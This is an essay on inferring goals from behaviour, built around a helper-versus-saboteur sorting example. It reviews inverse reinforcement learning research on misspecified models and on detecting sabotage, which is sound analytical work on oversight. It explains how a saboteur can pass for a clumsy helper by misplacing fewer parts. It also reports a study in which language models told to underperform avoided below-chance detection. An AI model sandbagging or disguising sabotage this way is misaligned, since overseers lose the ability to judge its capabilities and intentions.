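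Preferring the simpler explanation can't separate a saboteur from a perverse helper. The saboteur's description has a minus sign in the reward function and the perverse helper's has one in the planner, so neither is obviously shorter. Simplicity might slightly favour a competent helper over a perverse saboteur, which behaves the same way but needs two minus signs. Most observers never compare saboteurs with perverse helpers because their models don't allow a negative β. In the calibration method of Ghosal and colleagues, for example, the lowest possible value is 0, which rules out perverse helpers before anyone observes their actions.

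### What watching in several environments can settle

Villin and colleagues cite results showing that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about its rewards that a single environment leaves. But these results assume that the observer already knows the agent's planner, so only the reward is unknown.

If both the planner and the reward are unknown, observing behaviour in new environments rules out some planner-reward pairs but not others. Suppose the collector empties the blue bin and a teammate puts every part in the red one. The collector then switches to red, and when the teammate finds out, it starts using the blue bin.

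| Explanation | Predicted bin after the switch | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Competent saboteur | Blue | Yes |
| Perfectly perverse helper | Blue | Yes |
| Uses the red bin out of blind routine | Red | No |
| Loves using the red bin | Red | No |
| Hates using the red bin and does what it hates most | Red | No |

The degenerate explanations fail because they copied only the behaviour seen before the switch. They can be repaired by extending the copy, for instance to a blind routine of using whichever bin the collector doesn't empty. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows what the person does in every environment, so the degenerate pairs reproduce all of that behaviour from the start. A real observer sees only a few environments, and can reject an explanation that has to be rewritten after every new one. That objection doesn't apply to the perverse-helper explanation,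 which predicts every new case exactly as well as the saboteur explanation does.

Comparing environments also requires the planner to stay the same between them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes this for sufficiently similar environments, but calls it a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The paper also notes that this assumption does not rule out an agent that minimises the negative of the true reward.

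### Assumptions that break the tie

Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer whose model allows only for random error can't tell which is true. To help tell them apart, Shah and colleagues consider assuming either that the person is close to optimal at pursuing their goals or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

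A teammate that puts 88% of parts in the wrong bin is nearly optimal if it is a saboteur and very poor at its job if it is a helper, so assuming that it is close to optimal favours sabotage as the explanation. This assumption correctly identifies a competent saboteur, but it would also lead an observer to mistake a loyal teammate that makes systematic errors for a saboteur. Knowing the teammate's goal in some tasks avoids this mistake, but only if the teammate sincerely pursues that goal in those tasks.

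Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They argue that people must share these assumptions, since people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, even though human observers can't separate the two from behaviour alone either. They don't say where the assumptions come from, except that people cannot learn them from observation alone.

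### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the planner rather than assume one. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function, runs an approximate value update, and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the same training method can fit the planner to known rewards or fit the rewards to a known planner.

The researchers simulated people walking through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards, some of them negative. Some people planned perfectly, some gave in to nearby temptations, some took long detours to avoid temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without, making twelve in all. The researchers scored each method by how much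 of the maximum reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the rewards that method inferred.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

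Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but only with a tie-breaking assumption. The method without that assumption scored 2.6% for every type of simulated person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred depended little on which type it observed. Yet it was better at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the moves of simulated people who planned perfectly, against 64% for the same method started from a perfect planner. An observer can therefore predict an agent's behaviour very well while having a useless model of what it wants.

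Another weakness of the learned planners was that they were only approximate. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, the score for people who planned perfectly rose from about 87% to 98%. They conclude that using an approximate planner hurts more than learning people's biases helps. Their figures support this for all six types without noise, where the exact planner did better than the learned ones even when the person was biased. But the better choice depends on how noisy people are, because with the noisy types the exact planner's score fell as low as 9%, while the learned planners scored at least 75%.

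The simulated people all pursued their own rewards reasonably well, so a perfect planner was a good starting point. The study did not include anyone who reliably worked against their own interests, or any real people, whose true rewards the researchers would not have known.

### Declaring how bad a teammate might be

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without choosing a specific planner. The observer sets a limit in advance on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of the best possible, then keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit. The result is a feasible set of reward functions rather than a single one.

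In their theory, rewards are never negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. At the bins, a part in the right bin is worth w and a part in the wrong bin is worth 1 − w. A helper has w = 1, a saboteur has w = 0, and a teammate that doesn't care has w = 0.5. Compared with the best possible result, a teammate that puts 12% of parts in the right bin loses 0.88 per part if it is a helper and 0.12 if it is a saboteur. The feasible set of rewards depends on how large a loss the observer allows.

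| Largest loss per part the observer allows | Feasible values of w |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 to 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.78 |
| 0.88 | 0 to 1 |

If the declared limit is below 0.88, the observer rules out a fully loyal teammate, and if it is 0.88 or more, the observer learns nothing. Indifference is always feasible, because a teammate who values both bins equally loses nothing by choosing either. Kim and colleagues note that such uninformative rewards remain in the feasible set, and they use additional rules to choose from the set.

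They prove that the feasible set never grows as people are added. With enough variety in the behaviour, it can come close to the set of rewards that would make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if nobody they observe is near optimal. They also construct cases where two standard methods, one that assumes Boltzmann-like noise and one that ranks people by how well they do, keep making a sizeable error, although the data are good enough to make their own method's error arbitrarily small.

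None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the declared limits supply information about planners that behaviour can't provide. The guarantees hold only if the limits don't rule out the true reward function and everyone's behaviour is evidence about the same reward function. Suppose a second teammate puts 88% of parts in the right bin, and the observer allows each teammate a loss of up to 0.12. Only values of w between 0.43 and 0.57 fit both, so the observer would conclude that the team hardly cares where the parts go, even if one member is a helper and the other a saboteur.

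### When the agent is known to be rational

Even if an observer were sure that an agent plans rationally, the agent's behaviour would not reveal all of its beliefs and intentions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that choose the decision with the highest expected utility according to their own world model. It assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of decisions in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

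In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two world models agree on everything the observer has seen but differ on these patients. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of them and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

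Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in a new environment. Ruling one out is easier if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment, and if the observer has seen the system in several environments. If the system has no information about the change except that it happened, the observer can't rule out any decision.

They call a system fair in intention if, according to its own model, its decision would have been just as good had the person belonged to a different group. Any record of behaviour is compatible with such a system, so an observer can never conclude that a system intends to be unfair. The observer can't conclude that the system is close to fair either. Behaviour does reveal something about how much harm the system believes a decision does compared with a default decision.

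Most of these results assume that the observer can see the utility the system is maximising, but with a possible saboteur that utility is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that pursues a hidden goal. In the medical example, the observer can put a lower limit on the second treatment's advantage over the first, as the system judges it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The limit is −0.4 if the observer sees the system's true utility, and −0.64 if the observer knows only that the hidden goal is met at least 90% of the time when the visible one is. With no known link between the two goals, the limit is −1, so the observer learns nothing from the behaviour.

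### Why most perverse planners are implausible

A natural objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people don't encounter perfectly perverse helpers. Such a helper would need a competent planner's skill to work out which action is worst, and would then use that skill to defeat its own aims every time. If the observer believes that one helper in 10,000 is like this and that 1% of teammates are saboteurs, it can still become 99% sure that a teammate is a saboteur. The tie between the two explanations then has almost no practical effect.

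This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a prior over planners that an observer can't check from behaviour. The observer could count mixed-up bins by questioning teammates whose loyalty nobody doubts. It can't count perverse helpers this way, because it only considers teammates loyal if their behaviour is good for the team, and a perverse helper's never is. Testing or training agents on their results doesn't help either, because both select for behaviour and would keep a perverse saboteur as readily as a competent helper.

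An observer that only wants to protect the parts doesn't need to tell a saboteur from a perverse helper, since both will do the same damage if they stay at the bins. The difference matters for assigning blame or correcting the teammate's planning. Correcting the planner would make a perverse helper useful, but a saboteur's planner has nothing wrong with it.

Evidence about the planner can come from inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and has to call or fold. Bob has been playing very confidently. If Alice wants to win money, her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is high. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, it estimates her chance from his confidence, which suggests that he has a better hand, and calls if it is low. She calls in both cases, but someone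 who could read the procedure could tell which it was. They could do so only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represented those things, and a brain has no such labels.

An observer also cannot dismiss planners that fail only sometimes as implausible, the way they can dismiss perverse planners. Suppose a teammate sorts ordinary parts correctly but puts the rare valuable ones in the wrong bin. It could plausibly be a helper that makes mistakes under pressure, or a saboteur that waits until a mistake matters. Or suppose a teammate starts using the wrong bin after someone has tampered with it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can describe this teammate as a rational agent whose reward function covers both situations, or as an agent with its original values whose planner no longer follows them. Both descriptions fit the behaviour before and after the tampering,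 so the observer needs other knowledge to decide whether tampering can make a loyal teammate use the wrong bin.

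## How far the inferred goal can be from the true one

Because behaviour alone can't reveal a teammate's planner, an observer has to assume one, and it will never match the real teammate exactly. A small mismatch might cause only a small error in the inferred goal, or it might make a helper look like a saboteur. Researchers have found both results in simulations and theorems, depending on the size of the mismatch and how they measure the error.

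### Biases as changes to the planning update

Chan and colleagues compared several biases by writing each as a change to the value update that a full planner repeats until the values stop changing.

| Part of the update | Bias | What the simulated person does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Weights actions by exp(β × value) instead of always taking the best one |
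| Chance of each outcome | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n, so that for large n the likeliest outcome looks certain |
| Chance of each outcome | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Size of the reward | Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily than gains |
| Sum of present and later rewards | Extremal bias | Judges a path by its most intense reward instead of the total |
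| Weight on later rewards | Short-sightedness | Uses a low γ, stops after h passes, or discounts the near future steeply and the far future little |

They tested these biases in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states paid a reward, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the observer used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the candidates.

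The researchers scored the observer by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function. An observer that considers all 64 reward functions equally likely has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. The loss is 0 if the observer is certain of the true function, and it has no upper limit if the observer is confident of a wrong one.

When the observer knew the person's bias and its strength, it learned more from the biased person than from a perfect planner in at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. With 30 steps, it learned the most from optimists at one strength, then from people with an illusion of control and people with Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

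Noise in a teammate's choices shows how much the teammate cares. Let w be the value that a teammate places on a part in the right bin, with w = 1 for a helper and w = −1 for a saboteur. A perfectly rational teammate with any positive w always uses the right bin, so its choices reveal only the sign of w. With Boltzmann noise at β = 2, a teammate with w = 1 misplaces 12% of parts and one with w = 0.5 misplaces 27%, so the error rate also reveals the size of w. Chan and colleagues prove this for a single choice between two actions.

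When the observer assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 and the person had a different bias, inference became so poor that the observer could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than any difference between the biases under the right model. The same assumption also did badly in the driving simulator.

In the bin example, an observer can also do worse than its prior. Before the teammate drops any parts, the observer gives "helper" a probability of 99%, which is a log loss of 0.01 if the teammate is a helper. If that helper has mixed up the bins and puts four parts in the wrong one, the probability falls to 3% and the log loss rises to 3.4.

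In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. In the bin example, this corresponds to an observer that allows for swapped bins but misjudges how common they are. If it puts the share of helpers with swapped bins at 1% when the true share is 5%, the probability it assigns to sabotage levels off at 50% instead of 17%. For an observer that ignores swapped bins, that probability goes to nearly 100%.

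All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that real people have a mixture of biases, some undiscovered, and that nobody knows their true reward functions well enough to measure how accurately an observer infers them.

### A tiny mismatch and a huge error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relation between the error in the observer's model and the error in the inferred reward. They measure the first by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

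D = Σ_a π*(a) × ln(π*(a) / π̃(a))

π*(a) is the person's actual probability of taking action a, and π̃(a) is the probability the observer's model gives that action for a person with the same reward function. D is 0 if the two agree and grows as the model gives less probability to things the person often does. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers θ, assume the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable, and measure the error by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

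Their first theorem shows that the inferred goal can be far from the true one even when D is small. It covers any decision problem in which actions vary continuously, any model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on D, however small. For every combination of these, some person stays within the limit in every situation, yet the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ. The recorded actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error.

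In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are more attractive if θ is near 1, and low numbers if θ is near 0. The observer sees a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is near 0, this person hugely overrates a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is narrow, this barely changes the person's behaviour overall, and narrowing the interval further brings D as close to 0 as one likes. The true θ is near 0, so the inference is off by almost the full range.

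Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. To build it, someone has to look at the recorded actions first and then invent a person whose quirks occur at exactly those actions. Such a person would also be very unlikely to choose actions right next to the recorded ones. The construction also needs continuous actions. With only two bins, a quirk that misleads the observer in the long run has to misplace a large share of the parts, which makes D large.

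### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem gives an upper limit on the error, but it needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the log-probability of the action must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. If this holds, then on average

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is now the divergence at the true reward function, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error.

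The proof is short when data are unlimited. Here, the observer's surprise at an action means −ln of the probability of that action under the observer's model.

1. The inferred θ is the one with the lowest average surprise.
2. By strong log-concavity, the average surprise at the true θ is higher than this minimum by at least (c / 2) × (inferred θ − true θ)².
3. No model can bring the average surprise below a floor set by the randomness of the person's behaviour, and at the true θ the observer's model is exactly D above that floor.
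4. The gap in step 2 therefore can't exceed D, which gives the bound.

Hong and colleagues suggest that strong log-concavity is natural for many kinds of behaviour. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. But they give a small grid in which the assumption fails, because moving up is the best first step when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that an observer that relies on the bound when the assumption is false could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

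For two systematic biases, they also bound D itself. If the person has a wrong picture of what actions do, then

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ_P measures how far the person's beliefs about outcomes are from the observer's model in the worst case. If the person is short-sighted, with a discount factor γ* where the observer assumes γ̃, then

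D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃) × (1 − γ*))

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, so a small enough bias causes only a small mismatch. But the limits are very loose. In the paper's gridworlds, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.98, the factor multiplying Δ_P is 100,000.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten players

The experiments tested whether the error shrinks with the mismatch for natural biases. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. There was lava along the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, which it searched for between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint.

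In every grid, a small divergence D came with a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally to D. The same false belief about slipping caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but D was also larger there. D was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the lander, and another had not finished learning the game.

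The researchers then recorded ten people playing with simplified controls and trained a program to imitate the pooled games. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the middle. The researchers treated the imitation as the true human policy and gave the observer a series of models that blended it with near-perfect play. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model came closer to the human policy.

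This is encouraging, but the design makes success easier than it would be outside the laboratory. The observer's model is a blend that moves in a straight line towards the human policy and ends up identical to it. Researchers improving a model of human behaviour don't know the target in advance and might fix one bias while making another worse. Pooling ten people's games also hides any habits that differ from person to person.

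### Why the two studies agree

Chan and colleagues found that inferring a goal with a wrong model can be worse than not inferring one, while Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred goal shrinks as the assumed model gets closer to the person's actual behavior. These results are compatible, partly because they concern mismatches of different sizes. An observer that assumes mild noise when the person plans only a step or two ahead has a very inaccurate model, and Hong and colleagues' bound allows for a large error in that case. Their result would also explain the finding that a rough model of the right bias helps.

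The two studies also measure error differently. Suppose a helper misplaces 30% of parts at random and the observer assumes β = 2. In the long run the observer infers w = 0.42 instead of 1, because the wrong β rescales w. If its only candidates are w = 1 and w = 0.42, and it considers them equally likely at first, its log loss starts at 0.69. Each part then adds about 0.12 to the log-odds against the true value, so after 50 parts the odds are about 330 to 1 against it and the log loss is 5.8. By Chan and colleagues' measure, log loss, the observer ends up much worse off than with its prior. By Hong and colleagues' measure, its estimate is off by 0.58, and it still infers that the helper is on the team's side.

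Hong and colleagues preferred to measure the distance between reward functions rather than how well a machine would perform with the inferred reward, because performance depends on where the machine goes next, and some environments magnify small errors. An environment can also reduce the effect of large errors, as happened in the driving simulator. For a driver that planned seven steps ahead, one standard method inferred reward weights that pointed in a very different direction from the true ones, with a similarity of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet a car that followed these weights scored 0.86 on the same merge, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is driving straight on at constant speed.

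### Wrong models that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong models are harmless, assuming unlimited data. They use two standards for a good inference. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order.

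If the real agent takes every action at least occasionally, an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard exactly when the agent takes the best actions most often in every state. The observer meets the stricter standard only if the agent is also Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different β. An observer that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any mistake in its model. Under the causal entropy model, in which the agent earns a bonus for varying its choices, only an error in the size of the bonus preserves the full ranking.

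At the bins, the weaker condition requires the teammate to put more than half of its parts in the bin it actually prefers. A helper with a 30% error rate meets this condition, but one with swapped bins does not. The condition applies to every state, so one persistent mistake breaks the guarantee. A helper that looks only one step ahead therefore also fails, because although it sorts ordinary parts well, it usually takes the shared part it should leave for the assembly.

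Skalse and Abate also showed that an observer with a wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of what actions do, can't be sure of meeting either standard. They expected at the time that a nearly correct value would still give a similar reward function, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* they found that this isn't guaranteed.

The later paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, and so are almost all pairs. Any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward function 0.5 or more away from the true one.

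Suppose the observer believes that a chute at the bins delivers 50% of parts, but the true figure is 51%. The teammate uses the chute so often that the observer infers each use must be worth 2 to them. The observer then looks for rewards *a* for a delivered part and *b* for a lost part that satisfy 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 2. One solution is *a* = −498 and *b* = 502. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly under the wrong belief, but with the real chute they make each use worth 0.51 × (−498) + 0.49 × 502 = −8, which would favour avoiding it.

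Such large, nearly cancelling rewards are implausible for a teammate, and Skalse and Abate say that limiting the allowed reward functions may avoid some of these failures. If a and b had to lie between −1 and 1, the one-point error about the chute could change the value of using it by at most 0.02. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one reward function fits the data best, which is why their bounds can be reassuring even though the worst case is not. Skalse and Abate object that the second assumption is false in most real cases, and that it's unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

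Another of their theorems is that, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward function almost into its opposite. In the bins example with β = 2, a teammate with w = 0.01 uses the right bin 50.5% of the time and one with w = −0.01 uses it 49.5% of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same, but the first is slightly on the team's side and the second slightly against it. This affects teammates who hardly care where the parts go, but not committed helpers, who would have to change their behaviour a great deal to look like saboteurs.

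Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the reward functions it produces. Better models won't remove the need for this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be completely free of error, whether it comes from psychology or is learned from data.

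### When a helper looks like a saboteur

None of these papers deals with accusations, so they don't connect reward error to a verdict. The observer judges a teammate by the sign of the inferred weight. If the true weight is w, the verdict can flip only if the inferred weight is off by at least |w| in the direction of zero. An observer can therefore be quite wrong about how much a teammate cares and still be right about which side it is on.

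The divergence D also tells how fast the evidence builds up. When the observer compares a helper with a saboteur, each part changes the log-odds of sabotage by an average of

D(behaviour, modelled helper) − D(behaviour, modelled saboteur)

so in the long run the verdict goes to whichever goal has the smaller divergence.

| Teammate | Divergence from the modelled helper | Divergence from the modelled saboteur | Average change in the log-odds of sabotage per part |
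|---|---|---|---|
| Helper with 12% random errors | 0 | 1.52 | −1.52 |
| Helper with 30% random errors | 0.12 | 0.92 | −0.80 |
| Helper with swapped bins | 1.52 | 0 | +1.52 |

The divergences are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. The observer's model of a helper is wrong in both of the last two rows, but the divergence is about 13 times as large for the swapped bins.

The bound of Hong and colleagues depends on c, which is 0.42 at the bins when β = 2 and the observer considers only weights between −1 and 1. The squared error is then at most 2 / 0.42 = 4.8 times the divergence. The table compares this limit with the actual error for helpers with w = 1 and different error rates.

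| Parts in the wrong bin | Divergence | Inferred weight | Real error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 88% (swapped bins) | 1.52 | −1 | 2 | 2.69 |

A flip needs an error of at least 1, so the bound rules one out when the divergence is below c × w² / 2, which is 0.21 nats. This covers helpers that misplace up to about 37% of their parts. The true limit is 50%, at 0.43 nats, where Skalse and Abate's condition also fails. For the helper with swapped bins, the bound allows an error of 2.69, more than the full range of weights, so it can't rule out a flip.

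The limit depends on w², so a weakly committed helper with w = 0.5 is safe only up to 0.05 nats. It also depends on the range of weights the observer considers. If the observer allows weights up to 2, c drops to 0.07, because a very committed helper almost never errs and a little more commitment hardly changes its behaviour. The bound then no longer covers the helper with 30% random errors, although the observer would still judge it correctly.

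The bound can also limit how often an observer accuses helpers. Every helper it wrongly judges hostile adds at least w² to the total squared error, so

share of helpers judged hostile ≤ 2 × (average divergence) / (c × w²)

If 5% of helpers have the bins swapped and the rest fit the model, the average divergence is 0.05 × 1.52 = 0.076 nats, and the observer accuses at most 36% of helpers in the long run. It actually accuses 5%, so the bound is valid but far from tight.

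These limits concern the long run. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would recover the true reward from the recorded actions, so the bound doesn't cover cases where random errors happen to make those actions misleading. The helper with 30% random errors still has a 7.9% chance of looking more like a saboteur than not at some point, and an observer that acts at that moment falsely accuses it.

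The bound averages over the situations a teammate meets, so a serious but rare misjudgement may do little harm. For example, if a helper looks one step ahead and makes Boltzmann errors with β = 2, each shared part it meets raises the observer's log-odds of sabotage by 6.1 on average, and each ordinary part lowers them by 1.5. In the long run, the observer will come to trust the helper if fewer than one in five of its decisions involve a shared part. If more do, the observer will become certain that the helper is a saboteur.

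An observer can't calculate the divergence D from a teammate's behaviour alone, because D compares that behaviour with what the model predicts for the teammate's *true* goal. The divergence is 0 if it is calculated from the inferred goal, because the helper with swapped bins behaves exactly as the model predicts for a saboteur. Measuring D requires watching people whose goals are already known, as Hong and colleagues could do because they chose where their players were supposed to land.

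Neither Chan and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested a saboteur. The four simulated drivers differed only in how much weight they gave to speed, and the Lunar Lander players all wanted to land safely. The results show how far an inferred reward can be from the true one, but not how often an observer with a wrong model would accuse a helper or miss a saboteur.

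## Saboteurs who look clumsy, and the evidence that tells them apart

Everything an observer does to avoid accusing clumsy or misinformed helpers also makes saboteurs harder to detect. An observer can easily miss sabotage if it expects many mistakes, or if it expects every saboteur to do as much harm as possible.

### How a saboteur passes for a helper

An observer can lower β to avoid false accusations. At β = 0.2, it expects a helper to misplace 45% of parts, so each wrong bin adds only 0.2 to the log-odds of sabotage. It needs 23 wrong bins in a row to consider sabotage more likely than not, compared with 3 at β = 2. If a saboteur misplaces 88% of parts, the observer needs to see about 30 parts on average to reach that conclusion, and about 27 of them are lost. At β = 2, it needs to see about four.

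A saboteur can also avoid detection by the observer with β = 2 if it misplaces only 30% of parts. The log-odds of sabotage then fall by 0.8 per part on average, as they do for a helper with a 30% error rate. After ten parts, the observer typically puts the probability of sabotage at about three in a million.

The same thing happens at any β and for parts of any value, because the log-odds after a whole record are

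−4.6 + β × (value of misplaced parts − value of correctly sorted parts)

A saboteur that destroys less than half of the value it handles will therefore look more and more like a helper to the observer over time. This happens even if it misplaces 300 of 1,000 parts, when the observer expects a helper to misplace about 120.

The observer misses this because its model contains only one kind of saboteur, which misplaces 88% of parts. If it assumed instead that saboteurs misplace 30%, each wrong bin would add 0.92 to the log-odds of sabotage and each right one would subtract 0.23. A saboteur who misplaces 30% would then raise the log-odds by an average of 0.12 per part, and after about 40 parts the observer would typically consider sabotage more likely than not. But this test works only if all helpers misplace about 12% of parts. If one helper in twenty misplaces 30%, the probability of sabotage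 levels off at 17%, as it did with the swapped bins.

### What clumsiness cannot explain

Some records are too poor for random error to be a likely explanation. A helper that makes only random errors does no worse than a coin toss, even at β = 0, so the probability that it misplaces nine parts in a row is at most 1 in 512. For a saboteur with β = 2, the probability is 32%. Nine wrong bins in a row raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to 62%, even if the alternative is a helper that chooses at random. After eight, the probability is 48%.

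The observer with β = 0.2 needs 23 wrong bins in a row to identify a saboteur because it assumes saboteurs are as clumsy as helpers. If it instead compares a clumsy helper (β = 0.2) with a reliable saboteur (β = 2), it needs only seven.

Psychologists use this reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss or blindness. In a forced-choice test, the examinee answers many two-choice questions, guessing when unsure. Someone who can't tell the answers apart gets about half right, so a much lower score suggests that the examinee recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering during forensic psychiatric examinations* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row,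 and guessing produces ten straight wrong answers only about 0.1% of the time.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, forced-choice tests correctly clear about 95% of honest examinees but catch only 40–60% of fakers. About 40% of fakers avoid the right answers, which is the pattern these tests are designed to detect, while 45–50% mix right and wrong answers to imitate guessing.

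These imitations are imperfect, because people who try to produce a random sequence alternate about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green blindness over 100 trials, then compared the 73 who said they had tried to answer at random with simulated guessers. The number of right answers did not distinguish the two groups. In the standard version of the test, however, the number of alternations would correctly identify the faker in a random pair of one faker and one guesser about 69% of the time. In a second version, with squares of varying faintness, the figure was 58%, too close to chance to count as evidence.

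The worse-than-chance test also missed language models that had been told to do badly. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on multiple-choice questions with ten options. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and none scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction by giving the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. In physics, its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was the fifth option rose by 33 percentage points. The other two models largely ignored the instruction, although they were able to avoid correct answers. When told to choose the least likely answer, they scored as low as 2–3% in some subjects.

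A score below chance shows that an examinee had information about the right answers, but it shows intent only if the examinee also knew which answers the examiner counted as right. Someone who can see colours is unlikely to be wrong about which square is green. But a helper that has mixed up the bins misplaces 88% of parts while trying to sort them correctly.

### The price of an excuse

A helper that isn't a saboteur can do reliably worse than chance only by making a systematic error, and each such error the observer allows for makes some saboteurs harder to identify. Suppose the observer considers three errors, such as a mixed-up map, a misheard instruction and a fixed habit. Each is half as common as sabotage and makes 0.5% of helpers use the wrong bin as often as a saboteur does. The probability of sabotage can then reach at most 67% if the model includes one of these errors, 50% if it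 includes two, and 40% if it includes all three. With all three, an observer that accuses a teammate only when sabotage is more likely than not will never accuse anyone.

Accusing at 50% makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missed sabotage. If p is the probability of sabotage, accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not accusing has an expected cost of p × M. The observer should therefore accuse when

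p > F / (F + M)

If missing sabotage is ten times as bad as a false accusation, the cut-off for accusing is 9%. At the 17% ceiling, accusing is worthwhile if missing sabotage is at least five times as bad, even though five out of six accused teammates would be loyal.

Suppose an observer watches a teammate place ten parts and accuses it of sabotage if it misplaces at least a certain number. Helpers misplace 12% of parts at random, while saboteurs misplace 88%, or 30% if they hold back. With a higher cut-off, the observer falsely accuses fewer helpers but misses more saboteurs.

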